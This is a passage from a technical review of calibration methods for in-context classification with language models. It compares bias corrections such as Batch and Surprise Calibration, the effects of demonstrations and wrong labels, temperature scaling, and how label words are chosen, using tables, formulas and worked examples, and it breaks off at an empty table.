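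The Batch Calibration paper describes its correction both as dividing by the mean probability and as subtracting the mean log-probability, but these are different operations. If a label has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two texts, its mean probability is 0.5, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.3. Two teams can therefore both report results for "Batch Calibration" after computing different priors.

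With two labels, contextual, domain-context and batch corrections each set a new cut-off and differ only in where they put it. Zhou and colleagues compared them on 13 tasks, most of which involve more than one text. The table gives accuracy in percent with one demonstration per class.

| Correction | PaLM 2-S, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-S, QNLI | PaLM 2-S, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
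| None | 66.2 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 93.6 |
| Contextual | 62.4 | 77.8 | 56.9 | 95.5 |
| Domain-context | 65.0 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 94.3 |
| Prototypical | 67.7 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 95.7 |
| Batch | 74.4 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 95.4 |

All four corrections helped on film reviews, where each input is a single text. On QNLI, all but the batch average lowered accuracy. Prototypical calibration was the least predictable there, with a standard deviation of 17.7 points across sets of demonstrations. It also needed more than 500 unlabelled texts before its accuracy stabilised, while the batch average worked well with about ten.

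Batch Calibration lowered accuracy on some tasks. The accuracy of PaLM 2-L, the largest PaLM 2 model, fell from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP, which tests whether two questions do.

The paper also describes a version that uses labelled examples to choose how strongly to correct for the prior. It subtracts γ times the log of the estimated prior from the model's log probabilities, so a γ of 0 makes no correction and a γ of 1 gives the ordinary one. When γ was chosen using 128 labelled examples per class or task, average accuracy for PaLM 2-S rose from 74.3% to 75.3%.

 

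### A prior for each query: Surprise Calibration

The methods described so far compute one label prior and apply it to every text. That suits a fixed prompt, but many systems choose new demonstrations for each query, usually the labelled examples most similar to it. The label prior can then change from one query to the next, and measuring it again for each query multiplies the number of model runs.

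Tan and colleagues estimate the change from how far each demonstration's label departs from what the model expected. Just before the label appears in the prompt, the model already assigns a probability to every class. For a demonstration with label *y*, the method records one number per class *c*:

$$s_c=\begin{cases}-\log p(c) & \text{if } c=y\\ \log p(c) & \text{if } c\neq y\end{cases}$$

If the model gave "Positive" 0.9 and the label turns out to be "Negative", the entry for Negative is −log 0.1, or 2.30, and the entry for Positive is log 0.9, or −0.11. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, reads these vectors in order and outputs an adjustment *a* for each class. The corrected score for a query *x* is

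$$\log P_{\text{corrected}}(y\mid x)=\log P(y\mid x,C)+a_y$$

Unlike the other three methods, this one requires labelled training data. The researchers train the network to assign high probability to the correct label of each training query.

On eight datasets with three demonstrations per query, average accuracy rose from 74.1% to 78.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 77.4% to 81.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Batch Calibration reached 76.5% and 78.8%. The paper reports its method matched or beat the best alternative in most cases, but its results show this in only 8 of the 16 model-dataset combinations.

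The size of the surprise also seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. When the team kept only the sign of each entry, accuracy fell by less than one point on SST-2, MRPC and QNLI and rose slightly on MNLI. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on labelled examples and from knowing which labels the demonstrations had.

### The assumption that classes are equally common

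The main results for all four methods are accuracies or macro-F1 scores, which don't measure statistical calibration. In theory, Surprise Calibration is the most likely to lower ECE because its training penalises confident errors, but the comparison above covers only accuracy.

Bayes' rule shows when removing a label prior should produce sound probabilities. Let π_M(*y*) be the model's label prior and π(*y*) the true frequency of class *y*. Suppose the model judges correctly how strongly a text *x* points to each class, which is the likelihood *P*(*x* | *y*), and errs only in its prior. Then

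$$P_M(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,\pi_M(y),\qquad P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,\pi(y)$$

and therefore

$$P(y\mid x)\propto P_M(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_M(y)}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the values must still be rescaled to add up to one. The full correction divides by the model's prior and multiplies by the true class frequencies. The multiplication has no effect when the classes are equally common, but otherwise omitting it discards information about how common each class is.

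Consider an invented batch of 100 reviews, 90 of them negative, and a classifier that is already well calibrated. It gives "Negative" a probability of 0.95 for 80 clear reviews, of which 76 are negative, and 0.70 for 20 doubtful ones, of which 14 are negative. Its average prediction is 0.90 for Negative and 0.10 for Positive, exactly the true frequencies. For a doubtful review, batch correction gives

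$$\frac{0.70}{0.90}\approx0.78\qquad\frac{0.30}{0.10}=3.00$$

After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.21 for Negative and 0.79 for Positive. The correction reverses a sound prediction for each of the 20 doubtful reviews.

| | 80 clear reviews | 20 doubtful reviews | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | Negative at 0.95, 95% right | Negative at 0.70, 70% right | 90% | 0 |
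| After batch correction | Negative at 0.68, 95% right | Positive at 0.79, 30% right | 82% | 0.32 |

The corrected classifier is underconfident on the clear reviews and badly overconfident on the doubtful ones. Averaging log-probabilities instead would also fail, because it would give the doubtful reviews 0.16 and 0.84. Multiplying 0.21 and 0.79 by the true frequencies, 0.90 and 0.10, and rescaling restores the original 0.70 and 0.30.

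Some users may still prefer the corrected labels. Correction reduces the share of negative reviews the classifier finds from 100% to 84% but raises the share of positive reviews it finds from 0% to 60%, so the average across the two classes rises from 50% to 72%. Someone searching for rare complaints might accept the lower accuracy, but should not read 0.79 as the chance that a review is positive.

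The other methods have the same problem in different forms. In contextual calibration, a prompt that correctly shifts the model toward negative reviews also shifts its answer to "N/A", so the division removes the correct shift. In domain-context calibration, the random words come mainly from negative reviews if the collection is mostly negative. Prototypical calibration drops the cluster weights and so treats the classes as equally common. Surprise Calibration can learn unequal class frequencies from its training labels, but these will skew its predictions if the test data have a different mix.

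### Independent tests

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested Batch Calibration on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They used eight open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by their count. They wrote each task in ten formats that differed in details such as punctuation and capital letters. Batch Calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly narrowed the gap between the best and worst formats for six of them.

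The researchers then removed examples from each task until the most common class made up 90% of those remaining. A model that always gives the most common answer would be 90% accurate on such data, so they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead, which is 1 when predicted and true labels agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. They ranked five approaches, with 1 as the best rank. One of the five was ordinary prompting with two demonstrations and no correction.

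| Approach | Average rank, original classes | Average rank, 90% in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary prompting | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Batch Calibration went from slightly better than no correction to worse, and its rank changed more than any other approach's. Seleznyov and colleagues attribute this to its implicit assumption that classes are evenly distributed.

Correcting for the batch average can do harm even when a model has no label preference to remove, because the average also depends on the mix of classes in the batch. Suppose a model classifies 90 negative and 10 positive reviews, all correctly. It gives "Negative" a probability of 0.97 for 70 of the negative reviews, 0.80 for the other 20 and 0.10 for the positive ones. The average is about 0.85, mostly because most of the reviews are negative. Using 0.85 as the cut-off turns the 20 reviews at 0.80 into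 false positives, and the MCC falls from 1 to 0.51.

Equal classes do not guarantee success either. For their benchmark *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had models decide whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault, and exactly half of the extracts did. They tested Qwen2.5-14B and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small on four collections of logs with three types of prompt, for 24 combinations. They counted a combination as degenerate if the model reported a fault in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases.

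| Type of prompt (8 combinations each) | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed demonstrations | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Three similar past cases, with labels | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Neither correction made much difference overall, and contextual calibration created two degenerate combinations where there had been none. One possible reason for the batch result is that a cut-off at the average may not split the predictions evenly. If a model gives "fault" a probability of 0.80 for 90 extracts and 0.10 for the other ten, the average is 0.73, and 90% of the extracts are still above it.

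Patel and colleagues point out that the share of positive predictions does not measure statistical calibration. A model could report faults in exactly half of the extracts and choose the wrong half. Besides balancing the predictions, the similar past cases raised F1 on two of the four log collections from 0.51–0.73 without demonstrations to 0.88–0.94. These scores come from the main benchmark, which used the models' written answers instead of token probabilities. Retrieved cases can give the model new evidence about a particular extract, whereas a fixed correction shifts the log-odds of every extract by the same amount.

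## How many examples the prompt holds, and whether their labels are right

Adding demonstrations to a prompt usually makes a model's answers more accurate, but its calibration can get better or worse. The corrections described so far leave the demonstrations unchanged and remove the label preference they introduce. The number of demonstrations and the correctness of their labels also affect how well the model performs the task and how much probability it gives to valid labels.

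### Calibration error from zero to eight demonstrations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, measured accuracy and ECE as they added demonstrations. They mainly tested the 7, 13 and 30 billion parameter versions of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of base models. For each test question, they took up to eight demonstrations from the training data. They used the highest answer-token probability as the confidence, calculated ECE with ten bins and averaged the results over ten runs.

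Four of the tasks were text classification. The other four were true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, for which each demonstration gave a written explanation before its answer. The table shows the ECE of the 30-billion-parameter model by number of demonstrations. The World Tree row has a gap because the prompt exceeded the model's length limit.

| Task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
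| AGNews | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| RTE | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| CB | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.216 | 0.217 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| SST-2 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| Strategy QA | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.161 | 0.152 |
| Commonsense QA | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.253 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
| World Tree | 0.112 | 0.211 | 0.251 | 0.185 | 0.206 | – |
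| OpenBook QA | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.255 | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.191 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration first worsens and then improves as demonstrations are added. SST-2 fits this pattern well. CB and OpenBook QA fit it partly, since their error fell after an early peak but stayed far above its starting value. But on AGNews the first demonstration removed most of the error, and on Commonsense QA the error rose and stayed high. The pattern is clearer in the smallest model, whose average ECE on the four classification tasks was 0.08 with no demonstrations, 0.16 with two and 0.10 with eight.

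A low ECE without demonstrations can be misleading, because a model that guesses between two labels with confidence near 0.5 is well calibrated but useless. With no demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.038 on SST-2 and an accuracy of 48.3%. One demonstration raised its accuracy to 79.9% and its ECE to 0.142.

The direction of the calibration error also differs between tasks. With one demonstration, the 30-billion-parameter model classified 93.0% of SST-2 reviews correctly. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of the ECE of 0.163, and underconfidence must account for the rest. On the question-answering tasks, the models were consistently overconfident.

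Some of these figures are in doubt because the paper's appendix gives different ECEs for the 30-billion-parameter model on SST-2 and CB, although the accuracies are the same. With eight demonstrations, the ECE on SST-2 is 0.080 in the main results and 0.287 in the appendix. If the higher figure is right, calibration on SST-2 did not recover. The ECEs for AGNews and RTE match, but neither task shows a clear rise and fall at this model size.

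A further experiment on SST-2 separated the number of demonstrations from their variety. With eight different demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy of 95.4% and an ECE of 0.064. When the researchers instead repeated a single review and its label, accuracy was 82.0% and the ECE was 0.111. Repeating the review but giving its label only once gave an accuracy of 60.7% and an ECE of 0.219. Part of the decline may come from majority label bias, because a repeated review shows the model only one label.

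### Whether a temperature repairs the error

Zhang and colleagues then tried to correct the calibration of LLaMA-2-7B, another base model, with temperature scaling. They fitted the temperature on labelled training data in three ways: once without demonstrations, separately for each number of demonstrations, and separately for each exact prompt. They also tested scaling-binning, which uses labelled data to fit a function that adjusts the confidences, sorts the adjusted confidences into groups of equal size, and replaces each one with its group's average.

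The table gives the ECE averaged over the six demonstration counts. These averages are calculated from the individual results because several of the averages printed in the paper do not match those results.

| Task | No repair | Temperature fitted without demonstrations | Temperature for each number | Temperature for each prompt | Scaling-binning for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
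| CB | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| RTE | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| AGNews | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Temperature scaling helped only a little, even when the researchers fitted it to the exact prompt. One likely reason is that it doesn't remove the label preference. If a prompt adds a shift *s* to the log-odds *e*(*x*) of every review, a temperature *T* turns *e*(*x*) + *s* into (*e*(*x*) + *s*)/*T*. This changes the model's confidence but leaves the point where it switches labels in the wrong place. A single temperature also cannot correct both overconfidence on some inputs and underconfidence on others.

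Scaling-binning did much better on SST-2 and AGNews, but the experiments do not show whether the fitted function or the grouping caused the improvement. Grouping also removes differences in confidence within each group, and the ECE does not measure this loss.

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) had more success with temperature scaling in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*. They fitted a temperature to each prompt using only its own demonstrations. As in Surprise Calibration, they compared the model's prediction for each demonstration with its actual label, but they did so to check whether the model was overconfident. They also trained CalibFormer, a small network that uses the model's top probabilities and its record on the demonstrations to estimate the chance that the model's next answer is right. Both methods adjust the model's confidence without changing its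 answer.

The table gives average ECEs with randomly chosen demonstrations. The Gemini row covers four tasks and the others cover eight. Dhar and colleagues used a smoothed version of the ECE, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Model | No repair | Temperature for each prompt | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
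| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

These models are trained to follow instructions, and the worst calibrated of them were probably overconfident on most inputs, which a temperature can correct. The benefit was less clear for Qwen3.5-9B, which was the best calibrated to begin with. Its average ECE fell, but its Brier score worsened from 0.308 to 0.321. A temperature fitted to a handful of demonstrations is a noisy estimate, and the noise can outweigh the benefit of the correction.

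CalibFormer was trained on three other models and ten other tasks, so its results suggest that miscalibration follows similar patterns across models. Most of the useful information came from two inputs, the model's confidence and whether its previous prediction was right. A version that received only these had an average ECE of 0.055, compared with 0.054 for the full version.

Without a repair, adding demonstrations improved calibration much less. Phi-4-mini's accuracy generally rose with the number of demonstrations, but its average ECE improved only slightly. On When2Call, which tests a model's decisions about when to use a software tool, the model's ECE worsened while its accuracy stayed stable. The choice of demonstrations had a larger effect than their number. Using the labelled examples most similar to each query raised Phi-4-mini's average accuracy from 59.0% to 69.8% and lowered its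 ECE from 0.257 to 0.183.

Dhar and colleagues also measured the ECE after in-context calibration, a bias correction that estimates the label prior by averaging the model's predictions on the demonstrations, leaving each one out of the prompt in turn. On Phi-4-mini, the correction raised the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.278 and lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%. This is one method on one model, but it confirms that removing an estimated label preference can make calibration worse.

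### Demonstrations with wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that wrong labels in the demonstrations often do little harm, although they should do great harm if a model learns the task from those demonstrations. They tested six models, from 0.8 billion parameters to GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing each label with a random valid one lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points of macro-F1 on classification tasks and 1.7 points of accuracy on multiple-choice ones.

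When a task has few classes, many random labels are still right (about half with two classes), so the researchers also tested demonstrations in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement it got from correctly labeled demonstrations. On classification tasks, its performance fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no demonstrations.

Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more than whether the labels were right. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the experimenters scored the labels directly. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by showing the valid labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout.

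*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) disputes how general this result is. Its experiments used GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, with varying shares of correct labels in the prompt. A straight line then summarises the effect:

$$\text{accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_1 s$$

Here *s* is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels, and the slope β₁ is how many points accuracy falls for each point *s* falls. In the main set-up the slope was 0.309, so making half of the labels wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points. On individual datasets the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest value was on a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels.

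Much of the disagreement comes from averaging and from the choice of tasks. Min and colleagues report an average loss, but labels matter a great deal on some of the datasets behind it. The slope was also low mainly where the model did poorly even with correct labels and so had little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues acknowledge that several of their models, when scored directly, barely beat guessing on many datasets.

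The effect of label correctness also depends on the scoring method. Some of the results that suggest labels hardly matter come from channel scoring, which measures how probable the input text is given each label instead of the reverse. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that accuracy rose less steeply with the share of correct labels under channel scoring than under direct scoring. Contextual calibration also lowered this slope, and it generally raised accuracy. This may be because wrong labels change the balance of classes in the prompt, and calibration can remove the resulting label preference.

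Neither study measured confidence, and there is little direct evidence on how wrong labels affect calibration. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) comes closest. Besides accuracy, it reports entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels, and log-likelihood, the log-probability of the correct label. For the 40-billion-parameter model Falcon-40B, averaged over 500 random sets of demonstrations, random labels clearly changed both measures, while the accuracy results were noisier. Log-likelihood reflects accuracy as well as calibration, because it falls both when a model makes more mistakes and when it gives less probability to the answers it gets right.

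Accuracy alone could miss the harm, because wrong labels may change a model's confidence without changing its answers.

Wrong labels would also distort the repairs that Dhar and colleagues tested, which assume the prompt's labels are correct. Suppose a model is right about 90% of reviews, but half of the labels in a two-class prompt have been flipped at random. Its predictions would match those labels only about half the time. A temperature fitted to them would then push the model's confidence towards 0.5, far below its real accuracy.

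### Separating the effects of one more demonstration

The effect of demonstrations on calibration is hard to predict because each one can change several things at once. By showing which words count as answers, it moves probability from other tokens to the valid labels. It also conveys the task, and it shifts the label prior. For a task with two labels, the raw label probability can be written as

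$$P_{\text{raw}}(\text{Positive}\mid x)=M\cdot\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(e(x)+s))}$$

*M* is the total raw probability of the valid labels. The fraction is the renormalised label probability, where, as before, *e*(*x*) is the evidence in the review and *s* is the label preference.

An increase in *M* can make a model look much more confident without changing the labels' relative probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a raw probability of 0.15 and "Negative" 0.05, and adding one demonstration raises these to 0.72 and 0.24. The renormalised probability of "Positive" is 0.75 in both cases. If answers like this one are right 75% of the time, the demonstration shrinks the gap between raw confidence and accuracy from 0.60 to 0.03, but the renormalised confidence is calibrated both before and after.

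Zhang and colleagues' results show signs of this effect. On AGNews, the average confidence of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.214 to 0.821 with the first demonstration. AGNews has four labels, so the highest renormalised probability cannot be below 0.25, and 0.214 must be a raw probability. At least some of the jump therefore came from probability moving onto the labels. The model also got better at the task, with accuracy rising from 37% to 83%.

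Their ECEs, however, may be based on a different kind of probability. On CB without demonstrations, average confidence was 0.193 and accuracy was 50%. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, here 0.307, but the ECE in the main results is 0.069, so the ECE and the average confidence cannot describe the same set of predictions. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the ECE curve reflects probability moving onto valid labels. Dhar and colleagues renormalised over the valid labels, which rules out that effect in their results.

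Tan and colleagues examined the shift in the label prior more directly. They added one demonstration at a time to a fixed set and estimated the prior for the positive class before and after. On all four two-class datasets, a positive demonstration moved the prior further towards "positive" the less the model had expected its label, and the same held for negative ones. They explain this by treating the model as if it weighed several possible tasks *z*. After a new demonstration (*x*, *y*), the prior for a label *y*′ becomes

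$$\mathbb{E}[P(y'\mid z)]+\frac{\text{Cov}\bigl(P(y'\mid z),\,P(x,y\mid z)\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}[P(x,y\mid z)]}$$

The averages and the covariance use the weights from before the demonstration. The first term is the old prior. The second term is positive if the tasks that make *y*′ common also make the new demonstration likely. Its denominator is small when the demonstration was unexpected, which makes the shift larger. A wrong label is usually more surprising than a right one, which suggests that it could move the prior further, but the experiment did not test wrong labels.

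*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) offers broader support for treating the label prior separately, with results from 12 classification tasks and 12 models. It attributes the instability of few-shot prompts mainly to a distorted prior, and reports that the models still estimate well how likely a text is under each label. To correct the distortion, it estimates the prior from text the model generates.

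An experimenter could separate these effects by keeping the same test questions and recording more than the ECE as demonstrations are added.

| Effect of a demonstration | Measurement | Correction for the resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability moves onto valid labels | Total raw probability of the valid labels | Renormalise |
| The model learns the task | AUROC for telling one class from the other | None; the model needs better demonstrations |
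| The label prior shifts | Label probabilities on neutral inputs, or on a batch with known class frequencies | Bias correction |

After renormalising and correcting the prior, any remaining calibration error would mostly be confidence that is too high or too low overall, which temperature scaling can fix. The AUROC isolates learning only if every test question has the same demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues drew new demonstrations for each question, so the model's preference for certain labels varied between questions and could change how the questions were ranked.

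Shuffling the correct labels among the demonstrations would be a useful control, because it would keep the prompt's layout, texts and class frequencies but remove the link between text and label. The difference in AUROC between the original and shuffled prompts would show how much the model had learned from that link. The experimenter would still need to measure the label prior for both prompts, because the shuffled labels may be more surprising to the model.

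### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

Recent models accept prompts with hundreds of examples, but more examples do not always raise accuracy. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) compares 128 and 1,024 examples on Qwen2.5-72B. Using 1,024 improved results on two open-ended tasks, Break and SMCalFlow. It lowered them on MNLI, which asks whether one text implies another, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

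The choice of examples still mattered with long prompts. With 128 examples, accuracy on MNLI was 61.6% when they were picked at random and 77.3% when they were picked by the paper's selection method. The method's advantage was generally smaller with 1,024 examples.

These experiments did not measure confidence. Zhang and colleagues used at most eight demonstrations, and Dhar and colleagues built CalibFormer for up to 20, so their results may not carry over to prompts of this length. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, list few-shot examples among the influences on calibration that researchers do not yet understand well. Someone with a thousand labelled examples, unlike someone with only eight, can spare a few hundred from the prompt and use them to measure the ECE and fit a temperature.

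## Which word stands for a class

In the experiments so far, each class already had a label word, such as "Positive" for a favourable review, and researchers mostly varied the text before it. They can also vary the verbalizer, which is the mapping from each class to the word or words that stand for it in the prompt. Changing the verbalizer can change a model's confidence about the same review.

### One review, three confidences

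Suppose a prompt contains two labelled demonstrations, one favourable and one unfavourable, followed by a new review and "Sentiment:". An experimenter runs the prompt three times, each time with a different pair of label words. When the labels are "A" and "B", only the demonstrations show which letter means favourable.

| Label words | Raw probabilities | Renormalised confidence in "favourable" | Label prior for "favourable" | Confidence after dividing by the prior |
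|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive / Negative | 0.54 / 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| great / terrible | 0.21 / 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| A / B | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The earlier formula, in which the log-odds are the evidence *e*(*x*) plus a shift *s*, helps to explain the differences because both terms depend on the label words. "Positive" and "great" differ here only in their label priors, so a bias correction removes the difference between them. With the letters, the model has no prior preference to correct, but the evidence is weak because two demonstrations give little information about what "A" means, and a bias correction cannot add that information.

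The three confidences differ, but each could still be calibrated. For example, 55% of all the reviews that get 0.55 with the letters may be favourable, and so may 90% of all those that get 0.90 with "Positive". But the ECE measured with one verbalizer is weak evidence of the ECE with another.

### Spaces, capitals and labels of several tokens

"Positive", "positive" and "positive" with a leading space are usually three different tokens, each with its own probability. An experimenter who measures only one can miss much of the probability the model assigns to the word.

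*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how the space before the answer letter affects results on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt ends with "Answer:", the experimenter can either add a space to the prompt and read the probability of "D", or leave the prompt as it is and read the probability of the token that combines the space with "D". Published work uses both conventions. On MMLU, a test covering 57 fields, all 15 open-weight models were more accurate with the combined token. ECE fell for 12 of them and rose for three.

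| Model | ECE, space in the prompt | ECE, space in the label token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.074 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.039 | 0.049 |

The same experiments compared letters with numbers as labels on Llama 3.1 8B. The ECE with numbers was 0.019, which is better than with letters when the space was in the prompt (0.026) but worse than with letters when the space was attached to the letter (0.005). The first comparison is the fair one because this tokenizer always separates a number from the space before it. Spacing therefore affected calibration more than the change of symbol did. These experiments directly measure calibration across label tokens, but the prompt spelled out the options, so the labels did not have to carry meaning as "great" and "terrible" do.

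Labels of several tokens need a scoring rule. The first token alone can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative", since both begin with "very". Researchers have often replaced such labels with single words such as "great" and "terrible". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) point out in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* that this is not practical for a dataset of bank customers' queries with labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate".

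Multiplying the token probabilities favours short labels, as the Port of Spain example showed for answers. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense did this with Llama 3.1 8B on questions from Yahoo, the model chose "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Averaging per token moved the excess to "Business & Finance", because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &". Their remedy is to take the per-token average (the geometric mean of the token probabilities) and then divide it by its value for content-free inputs. For a label *y* of *n* tokens and a single dummy input *x*₀, the score is

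$$\text{score}(y)=\left(\frac{P(y\mid x,C)}{P(y\mid x_0,C)}\right)^{1/n}$$

The root matters because long labels have tiny priors. Suppose a medical question raises the probability of "Health" from 0.02 to 0.10, five times its prior. It also raises "Business & Finance" from 0.000001 to 0.00002, 20 times its prior, because a question makes any topic name more likely than "N/A" does. Dividing by the prior alone therefore picks the wrong label. Taking the cube root to account for length reduces the 20 to about 2.7, which is below the 5 for "Health", so the right label wins.

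The table gives macro-F1 in percent for Llama 3.1 8B with five demonstrations.

| Scoring rule | Average of eight datasets | Banking77 (bank queries) | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 54.2 | 37.8 | 83.8 |
| Per-token average | 54.7 | 36.3 | 85.3 |
| Product divided by its prior | 15.4 | 0.1 | 84.0 |
| Per-token average divided by its prior | 63.5 | 59.5 | 78.0 |

Applying contextual calibration to whole labels without a length adjustment reduced performance on Banking77 to almost nothing. The adjusted version did much better there but worse on AG News, which has only four classes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think the correction was unnecessary on AG News because five demonstrations already show all four labels. They also report that the method gives more reliable confidence estimates.

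### From one word per class to many

Hand-chosen label words came into wide use with pattern-exploiting training, which Schick and Schütze (2020) introduced in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. The method uses a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. A pattern turns the input into text with a gap, and a verbalizer assigns one word to each class. For restaurant reviews, one pattern puts "It was ___." before the review, and the words for one to five stars are "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". Renormalising the model's probabilities for these words gives a probability for each rating. Schick and Schütze then trained the model further on a small set of labelled examples.

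Choosing label words takes some knowledge of both the task and the model. Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification*, used 50 labelled examples to search for them automatically and gave each class ten words. Average accuracy on four tasks was 57.2% with random words, 66.4% with the best automatic method and 69.1% with words chosen by hand. Random words gave much lower accuracy even though the models had been trained on the examples with those words as labels.

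A single word covers a class poorly, which is one reason to use several. A model may fill the gap in "A ___ question" with "physics", but that answer is ignored if only "science" counts. In *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2021) took related words from a knowledge graph (a database of links between words) and from lists of sentiment words. After filtering out unsuitable words, they still had more than 100 for every class.

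The experimenter then has to combine the probabilities of a class's words. If *V*ᵧ is the set of words for class *y*, the sum and the average are

$$S(y)=\sum_{v\in V_y}P(v\mid x),\qquad A(y)=\frac{1}{|V_y|}\sum_{v\in V_y}P(v\mid x)$$

Both need to be renormalised over the classes before they can be used as confidence scores. The average probability of 100 words cannot exceed 0.01, even if the model puts all its probability on them.

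Summing favours a class with more words, because every extra word adds to its total. It also favours a class with commoner words, which have some probability whatever the input. Averaging removes the advantage of having more words but not that of having commoner ones. Hu and colleagues therefore divide each word's probability by its own prior, *P*₀(*v*), before averaging:

$$D(y)=\frac{1}{|V_y|}\sum_{v\in V_y}\frac{P(v\mid x)}{P_0(v)}$$

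They estimate each word's prior as its average probability over 200 unlabelled texts, much as Batch Calibration later did for whole labels. The invented review below is unfavourable, but the positive class has more words, and its words are more common.

| Word | Class | Prior | Probability for this review | Probability divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | Positive | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
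| great | Positive | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| nice | Positive | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| terrible | Negative | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| awful | Negative | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

Summing the word probabilities gives 0.21 for Positive and 0.11 for Negative, so the answer is Positive with a confidence of 0.66. Averaging them gives 0.070 and 0.055, and the confidence is 0.56. If each probability is first divided by the word's prior, the averages are 0.57 and 2.25, and the answer becomes Negative with a confidence of 0.80. The review made every positive word less likely than usual and every negative word more likely, but this can't be seen from the raw probabilities alone.

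Averaging can also change the answer when an unlikely word is added. If the experimenter adds "superb" to the positive words and the model gives it 0.002, the positive average falls from 0.070 to 0.053, and the answer for the same review switches to Negative. Dividing by the prior reduces this problem, but a very rare word has a tiny prior that is hard to estimate, and a small error in it can distort the quotient. Hu and colleagues removed the half of the words with the lowest priors, as well as words that did not fit their own class better than the other classes.

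Their derivation also assumes that the classes are equally common, so the method can do the same damage on unbalanced data as Batch Calibration.

### What the extra words contribute

Hu and colleagues tested the steps separately on RoBERTa-large, a masked language model from 2019, without labelled examples. The table gives micro-F1 in percent, which equals accuracy on these tasks.

| Label words | AG's News | DBPedia | Yahoo | Amazon reviews | IMDB reviews |
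|---|---|---|---|---|---|
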